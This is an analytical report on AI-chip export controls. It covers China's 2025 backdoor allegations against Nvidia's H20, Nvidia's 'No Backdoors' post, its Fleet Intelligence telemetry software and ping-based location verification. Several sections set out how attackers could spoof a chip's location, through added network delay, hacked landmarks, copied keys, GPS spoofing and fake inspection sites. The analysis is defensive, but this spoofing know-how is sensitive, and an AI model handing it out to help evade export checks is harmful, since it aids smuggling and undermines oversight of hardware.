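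The danger to H20s in particular was smaller. The bill may not have covered them, because it relied on existing export categories and Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under the US performance limits. The bill had also made no progress since its introduction, and its sponsors later removed the passage on modifying chips. If Congress had passed it, Nvidia would have needed a software or firmware update to add anything to chips already in Chinese data centres. Their operators could have refused the update, but they would have missed security fixes and new CUDA features.

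The risk to a Chinese buyer in 2025 came mostly from future purchases and updates. Inspecting the H20 could not have removed that risk, and neither could Nvidia's denial, because the company cannot promise what Congress will do.

### Security concern or bargaining chip

There is a good case that China's concern was sincere. Ten days before the summons, its Ministry of State Security had warned on WeChat that foreign manufacturers might control chips remotely through deliberate backdoors, and suggested using domestic chips in key confidential positions. The notices to buyers were also strictest for government and security work, where a shutdown or leak would do the most harm. If Beijing had only wanted to win customers for Huawei, it would have had more reason to press the big commercial buyers.

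The timing looks more tactical. Chen (2025) noted in *For Nvidia* that the summons came days after US and Chinese negotiators met for trade talks in Stockholm. According to Notebookcheck, Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics argued that Beijing now saw Nvidia's hardware as leverage in negotiations because China had stronger alternatives of its own. Charlie Chai of 86Research expected mainly symbolic pressure, since most Chinese developers still depended on CUDA. But the timing also has an innocent explanation, since the CAC had little reason to question Nvidia about the H20 while Washington was blocking its sale.

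Domestic chipmakers also stood to gain, and Pan and Xiang both expected security fears to speed up the move to Chinese chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made the H20 an easy target by publicly saying that it was not advanced and that selling it could curb Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reported that scepticism about the H20 in China rose sharply afterwards. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argued that Washington's hope of keeping China dependent on US technology clashes with Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

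These motives are hard to separate, because a government that fears being cut off from foreign chips has a security reason to build up its own chipmakers. Beijing seems to have been worried about depending on a supplier under US control, and to have used the backdoor allegation because US lawmakers had made it easy to believe. Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market supports this reading.

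### The H200 in 2026

The H200 is much more useful than the H20 for training AI models. In 2025, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department cleared the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese firms in the six months to May 2026, according to records released by a House committee and cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026).

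This time Beijing was mainly responsible for holding back the chips. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. China was issuing import licences case by case, and the article reported that most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

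The reported reason for these limits was dependence on US technology, and AsiaOne did not mention backdoors. Officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training models, but should prioritise Chinese processors for inference, the work of running finished models for users. This would be a sensible precaution against losing access to US chips for any reason, because losing inference chips would force a company to cut off its customers, while losing training chips would delay its next model. But if Beijing thought Nvidia's chips already contained a working kill switch, it would be odd to let the country's leading AI companies train on them at all.

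On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its data-centre GPUs must use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where the hardware is (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*). The announcement came as Huang, newly reinstated as chief executive, prepared to face Congress over an espionage scandal (Yildirim, 2026, *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings*).

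Beijing does not seem to have responded publicly by 5 December. Its most recent comments on related matters came on 12 November, when a reporter asked about H200 purchases by a Chinese university and the foreign ministry objected to US "overstretching" of national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). AFP's *China says US using spy claims to justify technology 'blockade'* (2026) reported that Beijing also accused Washington of using spying claims to justify a technology "blockade".

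Nvidia has made location checks compulsory for some customers, though Congress has not yet required them. If the CAC returns to the subject, it will have a stronger example than it had in 2025. The compulsory checks support the Chinese argument that political pressure can change what customers must accept after choosing Nvidia, although they only report where a chip is.

### Control by Washington and takeover by outsiders

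The CAC chiefly feared that the US government, or Nvidia acting under US law, would use tracking and shutdown functions as intended. For a Chinese operator, the United States is itself the hostile foreign state, and a remote-disable function would let it shut down the operator's chips. Better protection for the keys would not prevent this, because the misuse would come from the authority that controls them.

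Neither the CAC's statement nor Yuyuantiantan's article described a criminal gang or an uninvolved government taking over an H20, so the episode is weak evidence about third parties. The designs that Yuyuantiantan imagined would differ greatly in how much an outsider could exploit them. A preset timer in the power module receives no commands, so nobody could take control of it over a network. A boot check would be more exposed, because an outsider might stop chips from starting by blocking or faking the location or authorisation data. A malicious update would give an outsider the most control, but the chip would first have to accept it as genuine, which would probably require breaking into Nvidia's update system or stealing a signing key. An attacker who managed that could disable H20s even if the chips had no governance feature.

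The summons may also have created a small security risk. To prove convincingly that a chip has no backdoor, Nvidia might have to share firmware code or circuit designs. Chinese intelligence services could then search that material for flaws in Nvidia chips running in other countries. It is not publicly known what Nvidia gave the CAC.

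## Nvidia's "No Backdoors" statement and its own tracking software

On 5 August 2025, five days after the Chinese regulator's summons, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, gave the company's fuller public answer in a short blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post makes a reasonable case against remote disable but never discusses location checks. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some customers to run a location check.

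### The arguments in the post

Reber objects to a fairly narrow category of hardware controls, those that can disable a GPU remotely "without user knowledge and consent". The proposals in Congress were public, so everyone would know about a switch they required, though customters might have no say in when somebody used it. The post's language about secret backdoors is therefore partly irrelevant to these proposals, but most of its arguments don't depend on secrecy.

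The most important argument concerns single points of failure. A kill switch would centralise control over many chips, so an attacker who took over the central system would control them all. Reber lists machines that contain Nvidia GPUs, including MRI scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. The list overstates the danger from the current bill, since the June 2026 amendment covers only data-centre products. The argument still holds, because a switch that stopped every AI chip in a large cloud would do serious harm. A location check also relies on a central server to collect the results, but an attacker who took over that server could not stop any chips unless another rule made their operation depend on the result.

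Reber also appeals to defence in depth, the practice of layering safeguards so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the others. A kill switch bypasses those layers because the chip is supposed to obey a valid command. This is a good objection to a crude switch, but a weaker one to a switch with its own safeguards, such as requiring signatures from several parties, waiting a week before acting, or stopping only a few chips a day. Reber doesn't consider designs like these. The argument barely applies to software that can only report a chip's location, although any extra program on a server is one more thing to defend.

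Reber's weakest argument is that companies have a duty to fix flaws. He recalls Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in ordinary processors that let programs read data they should not have had access to, and praises governments and industry for working together to remove them. He adds that established law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities rather than create them, but he doesn't name the law. He also assumes that a documented control is a vulnerability, which is the point in dispute. Signed firmware updates also let someone other than the operator change how a chip behaves, and security engineers consider them essential. Any control, whether a kill switch or a location check, becomes a vulnerability when the wrong people can use it.

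Another objection is that nobody can patch a control built into silicon. Reber calls a hardwired kill switch a permanent flaw beyond the user's control. That is right for a circuit, where replacing the chip might be the only sure way to fix a serious mistake. A remote-disable function in firmware or a location check in ordinary software would be easier to repair. However, a software check may rely on a private key fused into the chip, and no update can change that key if a thief extracts it.

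Reber warns that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", and cites the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access. His argument applies to tracking as much as to shutdown, since a foreign buyer might reject a chip because Washington can locate it or shut it down. China's regulator complained about both. But this argument is mostly about sales and the US government, and it would apply even if no criminal ever broke into the system.

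Reber also rejects the comparison between a GPU kill switch and "find my phone" or remote wipe on a smartphone. He writes that those are optional software features the user controls, whereas a kill switch is more like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia supports software for diagnostics, monitoring and patching, as long as the user knows about it and consents.

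This distinction combines three independent questions: whether a feature is software or hardware, whether it is optional or compulsory, and whether the customer or someone else controls it. Reber approves of optional software and condemns compulsory hardware, but he does not give Nvidia's position on compulsory software in the post.

### A tool for customers

Four months later, Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Star, says Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately in the preceding months. Customers would be able to choose whether to install it. Nvidia repeated that its GPUs had no kill switch and said it could not use the new service to control or act on a customer's systems.

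Nvidia's own announcement barely mentioned location. It described an "opt-in, customer-installed" service for spotting failing parts, overheating and wasted power, with a dashboard that could group machines by site. Nvidia also said its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology", which does not rule out tracking them in software.

Tom's Hardware pointed out at the time that Nvidia might see that smuggled GPUs had turned up in China, but could not use the service to switch them off. Nvidia released the service free to all data-centre customers in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence, according to Converge Digest (2026).

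### What runs on the server and what it sends

Fleet Intelligence has two main parts, an agent and a cloud service run by Nvidia. The agent is a small program that runs on each server containing GPUs and sends data to the cloud service. The customer's administrator installs the agent, creates an enrolment token on Nvidia's website and uses it to register the server.

The agent records how busy each GPU is, along with its power use, temperature, clock speed, memory and errors. It also monitors the server's CPUs, disks and network, and records its drivers and operating system. According to Nvidia's *Configuration* page, the agent by default sends health data every minute, runs an inventory every hour and checks the GPUs' identity every 24 hours. The documented data do not include models, prompts or training files. But a competitor or an intelligence service could still use a minute-by-minute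 record of how hard thousands of GPUs are working to work out when a company is training a large model.

The customer sees all this on a dashboard, so Nvidia's servers hold it too. The servers keep it for 365 days by default, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, though customers can change the period. Nvidia also collects anonymous data on faults across all its customers to help predict failures.

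Fleet Intelligence uses attestation to check each GPU's identity. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, a separate Nvidia service checks the GPU's signed answer and returns a pass or a fail. This works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The agent can monitor chips from the older Hopper generation, such as the H100 and H200, but cannot attest them. In December 2025 an Nvidia official told Reuters that the company was looking at options for older chips.

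The documentation is much less clear about location. The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", which can represent a data centre, a state or a country. The customer's staff assign these zones, so an operator could put a server in Shenzhen into a zone called Singapore. The agent's list of monitoring components does not include a location check.

According to the Reuters report, the software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services can. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) likewise describes a combination of server data and communication delays. The user guide and the agent's documentation don't explain how Nvidia times the replies or whether the GPU itself signs them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool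 Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that timing checks like this are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to reliably tell Hong Kong from Shenzhen, just across the border.

### Is the code open, and can it take orders?

Only part of the system is open to inspection. Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, and customers can write its output to a local file to see what it would send. But the agent depends on other Nvidia software, and Nvidia's *RPM Installation* page lists one required package whose name ends in "proprietary". Nvidia also runs the cloud service. Outside researchers can therefore check most of what leaves the server, but they must rely on Nvidia's account of what happens to it afterwards.

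Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it reports on the machine without changing its settings. Nvidia also told Reuters that its servers cannot write data back to the chip. The diagrams on Nvidia's *Architecture* page fit this claim. They show data moving from the GPU to the agent and then out to a dashboard or file, with no path for incoming commands.

The customer can also turn Fleet Intelligence off entirely. Nvidia's *Usage* page lists one command that stops the service and another that deletes the machine's enrolment, after which the machine sends nothing to Nvidia. A single setting disables attestation. None of these steps stops the GPU from working. Fleet Intelligence in its original form was plainly acceptable by the standard of the 2025 post.

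The agent is designed to be "read-only", but an attacker could replace it with a version that isn't. Installing the agent takes administrator rights, and it seems to keep them while running, since by default only an administrator can open its local connection. A malicious version could probably halt jobs or copy files on every server that installed it. Customers following Nvidia's instructions download and install each new version themselves, so an attacker who got into the publishing system would have to wait for them to update. Most software that administrators install across a fleet, including Nvidia's drivers, carries the same risk.

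Other attacks would take less skill but gain the attacker less. Someone who broke into a customer's account could see where its machines are supposed to be and how busy they have been, perhaps over the past year. Someone who stole an enrolment token could presumably register a false machine in the customer's fleet, especially one posing as a Hopper server, which would not have to pass attestation. Nvidia lets customers revoke tokens and set expiry dates. It also warns that typing a token directly into the enrolment command exposes it in the server's list of running processes.

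By default, programs elsewhere on the network cannot connect to the agent. Customers can allow connections so that their own monitoring systems can collect its readings, which the agent then sends over unencrypted HTTP. This might help an intruder already inside the data centre, but the customer chooses whether to enable it, and it is unrelated to export controls.

### From option to requirement

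Until the autumn of 2026, Nvidia avoided presenting the software as a way to enforce export controls. In October, MIT Technology Review asked whether the software could help prevent smuggling. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting, says that Nvidia declined to answer directly and sent a statement calling the diversion found so far "insignificant" compared with the computing power China already has.

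In the magazine's 12 November article, Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the House bill, also described his private talks with Nvidia. He said that when technical safeguards came up, the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) noted that the reported remark went further than anything Nvidia had acknowledged publicly.

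Foster has an obvious interest in the bill, and nobody else has confirmed what was said. But his claim is easy to believe, because by then Nvidia had spent six months offering customers software with most of the necessary functions. Foster said he never asked why the company had not already used it against smuggling.

Foster also told the magazine that he plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect. Most of Reber's arguments would then apply again, because the bill would restrict use of the chip rather than only require a report.

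The November Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. The stated purpose is to let these providers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, the US export-control bureau.

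Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date. The passage on Fleet Intelligence does not cover what happens to a provider that refuses, though Nvidia could presumably stop selling to it. Nvidia also did not explain how providers with Hopper chips should prove their identity, or whether a provider must send all the performance data or only what an audit needs. The existing settings would allow a provider to send only part of the data, because a customer can turn off performance readings and leave attestation and the inventory running.

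Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time of the announcement, fewer than the 136,000 or more that Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips are still there. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) expected the compliance measures to matter most to Nvidia partners that do business in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

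Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, confirmed the change of purpose before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), said that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He also said he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government needed to work together. The statement does not mention kill switches or backdoors, or repeat October's claim that diversion is insignificant.

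The Senate Banking Committee did not sound ready to leave the matter to Nvidia. Its chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Does a compulsory check fit the 2025 distinction?

This only partly fits the "No Backdoors" statement. Fleet Intelligence is still software that customers know about, but it will no longer be optional for neoclouds outside the United States. They will still be able to remove the agent from their servers, but they will have little real control over that decision if removing it means losing access to new chips.

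Nvidia's best answer would be that Reber was writing about the power to stop a chip, and the new requirement gives nobody that power. If a provider breaks the rule by deleting the agent, its GPUs will keep working. Anyone who steals the location records can't use them to cause an outage. Providers accept the requirement, like the site visits, as a condition of buying Nvidia's chips. They also use the tool themselves to satisfy an audit, so the US government doesn't need its own connection into the data centre.

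This answer is mostly convincing on security. Single points of failure, lost layers of defence and flaws in silicon are all much more serious for a function that can stop chips than for one that reports their location, so Nvidia can consistently oppose kill switches and require location checks. But by the same reasoning, the 2025 post gives Nvidia little basis for opposing the Chip Security Act's location checks, because Nvidia now intends to impose something similar itself.

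The answer is less convincing about consent. Unless Nvidia exempts existing fleets, providers that bought their GPUs before November 2026 will be subject to a condition they did not agree to at purchase. People who rent GPUs from a neocloud may not know that data about their use goes to Nvidia. Reber's post asked for the user's knowledge and consent, and a contract between Nvidia and the cloud provider doesn't obviously ensure that the provider's customers know or consent.

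Making the software compulsory also creates some security problems. More servers will run the same program with administrator rights, which gives attackers more reason to look for a flaw in it. As with the bill's reporting rule, an outsider who interrupts a provider's connection could make the provider seem evasive, and by default the agent retries a failed transmission at most three times. If researchers find a serious flaw in the agent, an ordinary customer can uninstall it immediately, but a neocloud that does so may appear to be hiding something.

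Nvidia could reduce this last problem fairly easily by promising in advance that a provider may suspend the agent during a security emergency, and by accepting a site visit as proof of location until a fixed version is ready.

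## Checking a chip's location by timing its replies

Ping-based location verification estimates where a chip is from communication delays, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence reportedly does the same. Most proposals to use the method against smuggling go back to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. An outsider who interferes with the timing can make an honest operator look suspicious. To do anything worse, the outsider would have to break into one of the computers that run the system, and the damage would then depend mostly on whether the software can do more than report information.

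### One check from start to finish

Suppose a cloud company has an AI server in Kuala Lumpur and must show that its chips haven't left. An implementation outline with the same title as the IAPS study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors to set out how this could work. In simplified form, a check goes like this:

1. Software on the server opens an encrypted connection to a landmark server, in this case in Singapore.
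2. The landmark sends a fresh random number and starts its clock.
3. The server's ordinary processor passes the number to the GPU, which signs it with its private key. The processor then sends the signed reply back. Most GPUs can't handle the network exchange themselves.
4. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and confirms that the signature belongs to the right chip.
5. The landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest result, because congestion can only make a trip longer. Other landmarks in the region do the same.
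6. A central system combines the results and records whether the chip could be somewhere forbidden. It flags a chip only if the suspicious readings continue for hours or days.

The landmark does all the timing, so nobody can cheat by changing the chip's clock. But the measurement also includes how long the GPU takes to sign and any delays inside the server, which make the chip look further away than it is.

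The check works only when the chip is installed, powered and online. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that it can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. If a smuggler intercepts a crate before anyone installs the chips, the system will show only that those chips never replied.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond (ms). The message has to go out and come back, so a round trip of t milliseconds gives an upper limit on the distance:

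distance ≤ ½ × 200 × t = 100t km

If the chip in Kuala Lumpur replies to the Singapore landmark in 8 ms, it is within 800 km of the landmark. The two cities are only about 300 km apart, but indirect cables, network equipment and signing time delay the reply. The check rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there through fibre would take at least 26 ms.

A smuggler with enough money could try radio or laser links, which carry signals at close to the full speed of light. The landmark can allow for this by using 150t instead of 100t. An 8 ms reply would then put the chip within 1,200 km, which still excludes Shenzhen. But IAPS tried the stricter formula on real ping times and thought it might fail to clear chips that are where their owners say they are more than half the time, because ordinary internet connections are too slow to meet it.

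In an IAPS example, a message from Tokyo to a landmark in Osaka took 4.665 ms one way, which puts the sender within 933 km and makes China implausible. A message from Shanghai, about 1,400 km from Osaka, took 24.24 ms, which only puts the sender within 4,848 km. The slower time would not show that a chip was in China, because a chip in Tokyo with a bad enough connection would give the same result.

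Slow replies are poor evidence of distance because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. The method is therefore much better at confirming that a chip is in a permitted place than at finding out where it is.

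### What an outsider can do by adding delay

Someone who controls a router between Kuala Lumpur and Singapore could add 20 ms to the round trip by delaying messages. The landmark would then measure 28 ms, and the limit would rise from 800 km to 2,800 km, which would put Shenzhen back inside the circle. Adding only 12 ms would bring in the south coast of Hainan, a Chinese island province about 2,000 km from Singapore. The chip would not have moved and its signature would still be valid, but its operator could no longer show that it was outside China.

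An internet provider, or a state that controls one, could do this. Flooding the data centre's connection with traffic might have a similar effect, but would be harder to control and easier to notice.

Delay alone cannot make a chip look nearer to any landmark. If the system uses only the 100t rule, extra delay enlarges the circles, and the chip's true position stays inside them. The attacker can create doubt about whether the chip is in Malaysia, but can't produce evidence that it is in Shenzhen, because that would take a fast reply to a landmark near Shenzhen.

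Some designs give up part of this guarantee for a more precise answer. In the implementation outline, landmarks regularly ping each other to fit a curve relating delay to distance, set so that about 95% of the observed distances are no greater than the curve predicts. If replies on local networks usually take much longer than the physical minimum, the system can draw a smaller circle than 100t. But the curve is a statistical estimate, so the smaller circle will sometimes exclude the chip's true location.

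An attacker can also shift a chip's estimated location by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment by Gill and colleagues in which such delays moved the estimate by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Smugglers can also rent private fibre that carries messages faster than the public internet. This can make a chip look closer than the curve predicts, although the messages cannot exceed the physical speed limit. A regulator would be wise to use the precise estimate to decide where to look first, and the cruder 100t rule as the basis for any accusation.

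According to the outline, spreading landmarks across many providers would make it very expensive to flood them all, and most floods last only hours. This protects the landmarks well but does much less for the operator, whose data centre may have only one or two connections for an attacker to overwhelm. A backup line from another provider would help, as would a record of the chip's past reply times. If a hall of several thousand GPUs replies in 8 ms on Monday and 28 ms on Tuesday, a network fault is much more likely than an overnight move to China, especially if other machines on the same line have also slowed down.

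### What an intruder would gain from each part

The software on the server only has to contact the landmark, pass a number to the GPU and return the signature. If it has only the rights it needs for this, an intruder who takes it over can stop or delay the replies but do little else. Administrator rights, which Fleet Intelligence's agent seems to keep, would give the intruder far more power. Whether to grant those rights is a separate question from timing, and it is the most important choice in the software's design.

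The network connection can also expose the server to unnecessary risk. In the outline, several landmarks contact the server, so its owner has to let their pings through the firewall, which may give strangers a new service to probe for flaws. It would be safer for the server to open a connection to each landmark. The landmark could then send its timed request through that connection, and the firewall could keep blocking unsolicited traffic.

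An intruder who controls the server but does not have the chip's private key still can't make the chip appear to be in Shenzhen. Each random number would have to travel to Kuala Lumpur for its signature and back, which would take too long. Someone who had stolen the key could answer directly from Shenzhen. But the real chip would still be giving fast replies in Singapore, and two fast replies from places 2,600 km apart would show investigators that someone had copied the key.

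Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest doing without the key. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which competing parts of a GPU update a shared counter, and this pattern can serve as a fingerprint. In tests on 24 rented H200 chips, they matched a new fingerprint to the right chip 98.8% of the time, or 100% when they took the better of two runs. They acknowledge that the method still needs testing on more chips, at different temperatures and against people trying to cheat.

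The fingerprint also takes about 2.9 seconds to produce. The landmark has to subtract that time, and a 1% error would amount to 29 ms, or 2,900 km of distance. The method would also give outsiders a new target, because the landmark needs a stored copy of the right answer to check a fingerprint, whereas it can check a signature with only the chip's public number, which is useless for forging replies. Anyone who stole the stored answers could impersonate every chip on the list, at least until the system's operator registered new answers.

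An attacker can do more by controlling a landmark than by controlling the network, because the landmark can be made to report any reply time. Suppose an attacker takes over a landmark in Hong Kong and makes it record a 1 ms reply from the Kuala Lumpur chip. The system would then have apparent proof that the chip was within 100 km of Hong Kong, which the attacker could not produce by adding delay. An attacker working for smugglers would instead make the Singapore landmark report fast replies from chips that are really in China.

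Other landmarks can expose a false report like this if there are enough of them. IAPS cited work by Jiang and colleagues in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the apparent location by about 700 km. IAPS thought a single landmark could cover a city or subregion in much of East Asia. Using only one would save money, but there would be no second landmark nearby to reveal that the first was compromised. Landmarks in China would give more precise results there, but IAPS warned that Chinese agents could get physical access to them.

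The central database is the best target for a spy, for the same reason that the Commerce Department's proposed record of chip locations would be a target. An intruder who could change the entries might delete evidence of smuggling or fabricate it. If each landmark signed its measurements, investigators could detect fake ones, but they would still need backups to detect deletions.

The greatest danger comes from the update channel, as it does with Fleet Intelligence. Operators can reduce the risk by approving each update and installing it on a few machines first. If the check is part of the GPU's firmware, its updates go through the maker's existing signing system. The check then gives whoever controls that system little new power, but more frequent updates would mean using the signing keys more often.

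### Reporting a failure or acting on it

Supporters of location checks tend to assume a design that can only report a chip's location. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Tao Burga, who has argued for such checks, said that verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface". He considered geofencing very different, because unauthorized people could gain the power to shut chips down. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, likewise maintains in *The Chip Security Act* that the location-checking software could not change a chip's performance, switch it off or see what it was computing.

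Burga's claim is too strong if taken literally, because the software, the landmarks and the database all give attackers new targets, even if the GPU's signing function does not. But he is right on the more important point that an intruder who controls every landmark in a report-only system can send the regulator many false alarms, but the chips will keep running.

The CAIS Action Fund describes how the software should behave, but developers still have to build it that way. "Report-only" should mean that the program accepts no commands except a request for a signature, has no permission to change the GPU's settings, and cannot update itself without the operator's approval. Outside experts could check the first two conditions by reading the code.

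Several of the same proposals also consider restricting chips that fail a location check. IAPS discussed "region locking", a form of geofencing that would stop or slow a chip whose location couldn't be confirmed. The implementation outline suggests that chips might slow down or switch off after failed checks, but only once engineers have thoroughly tested the system. With either feature, the attacker who added a 20 ms delay would not only raise suspicion but also cause an outage in Kuala Lumpur.

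Accidental failures would also matter more if the system disabled chips automatically. If half of honest users' chips failed the strict speed-of-light test, as IAPS feared, a report-only system would produce many useless leads, but an automatic one would shut those chips down.

Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that a chip could instead measure its own distance from trusted servers. Best warned that someone running a private data centre could set up fake servers to make the chip appear close to the trusted ones, so the chip would have to authenticate the replies. The measurements could be part of the chip's boot process, but then blocking the servers might stop it from starting. IAPS also points out that a chip enforcing its own region lock might need a reliable internal clock to track how long ago it last passed a check. The clock would give an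 attacker another part to interfere with, and a design that only reports the chip's location doesn't need one.

### Tests on real chips

The method has had few public tests on AI chips. Developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100, and Transformer reported that their landmarks were servers from Google Cloud Run, which rents computing by the second. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". It showed that an H100's built-in identity function can work with a timed ping, and that the landmarks don't need special hardware. It didn't show how often the check would fail across hundreds of thousands of chips, or how it would cope with someone trying to disrupt it.

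Google's servers are convenient but may not be ideal for timing a chip's replies. The implementation outline recommends data centres with direct links to local internet providers, because the private networks of large cloud companies can add misleading delays.

More detailed numbers come from Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented several GPUs and measured network delays using public landmarks, including RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measurement devices. The quality of the results depended heavily on how close the nearest landmarks were:

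| Test | Landmarks that gave a time | Result | False locations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server said to be in Sofia | 30 | Tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km | 9 of 11 (one of the 11 was the true site, so 9 of 10) |
| V100, an older Nvidia GPU | 167 | Within 270 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |
| B200, a recent Nvidia GPU | 169 | Within 44 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |

In the Sofia test, the system couldn't rule out Reykjavik. In the B200 test, the nearest landmark received a reply in 0.79 ms, which by the 100t rule put the server within 79 km. One of the 169 landmarks reported an impossibly fast reply from far away, probably because its registered location was wrong. The software discarded that reading because it conflicted with the other 168. It would also have discarded the same false report from a hacked landmark, but might have accepted it in a region with only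 two or three landmarks.

These tests timed the server's network connection, and Alpay and Alpay used separate software to fingerprint the GPU, so the results provide little evidence of how quickly a GPU can return a signed answer. The machines' owners also weren't trying to cheat. Earlier research cited in the implementation outline achieved accuracy of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks and similar accuracy in the United States with 450. The method needs separate testing in Malaysia and Singapore, where the checks would matter more.

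### GPS, inspections and other alternatives

Alternatives to timed pings are often more precise, but most are easier to fool. The details below come from IAPS and from Avellar and Grunewald.

| Method | What it can show | How someone could fool it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Position to within about 3–100 m | False satellite signals, for about $200 |
| Nearby networks and transmitters | Position to within about 50–500 m | Proxies or software-controlled radios, for under $120 in one case |
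| Timed pings | A region about 10–1,000 km across | Added delay, a copied key or a hacked landmark |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are on site that day | Dummy servers with copied serial numbers |
| Video inspection | What a camera on site can see | Staged scenes or AI-generated video |
| Mail-in inspection | Whether a chosen chip can reach a nearby US office in a day or two | A replica or a swapped serial number |

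GPS would be a poor choice even if nobody tried to fake a chip's location, because data-centre walls block the signals. A rooftop antenna would fix the reception, but it would also let anyone with a transmitter nearby make the chips appear to be somewhere else. Nvidia's location-tracking software doesn't use GPS, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

Physical inspections can't be hacked remotely, but inspectors can still be deceived. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a site with non-working replica servers carrying copied serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest switching on a sample of the chips and having each one produce a cryptographic proof of identity, which a replica could not do.

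CSET's September 2026 report compared the methods on four criteria: whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed pings currently meet all four. The others fall short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is a strong result within the model, but the scenarios are combinations of assumptions, not observations of real smugglers, who would change their behaviour once the checks began. The comparison also leaves out the harm to an honest operator from a false alarm or a break-in.

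CSET still calls the shortcomings of pings significant. It recommends inspections to follow up the leads that pings produce. The inspections would also help clear honest operators.

### Costs, and who should run the system

Published cost estimates range from under $1 million in total to $12.5 million a year, mostly because they describe different systems. The 2024 IAPS study put the total at under $1 million, including several years of maintenance. It assumed at most several dozen landmarks, each costing $1,500–3,000 to set up and $2,000–6,500 a year to run. Three dozen would cost $270,000–810,000 over three years, which is within the total estimate but leaves little for writing and testing the software.

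Transformer later attributed a much larger estimate to IAPS, of 100–500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year in total. Avellar and Grunewald use the same range for the landmarks and add up to $1 million for developing the firmware. So "under $1 million" originally covered a small but complete system, but in the later estimates it covers only the firmware.

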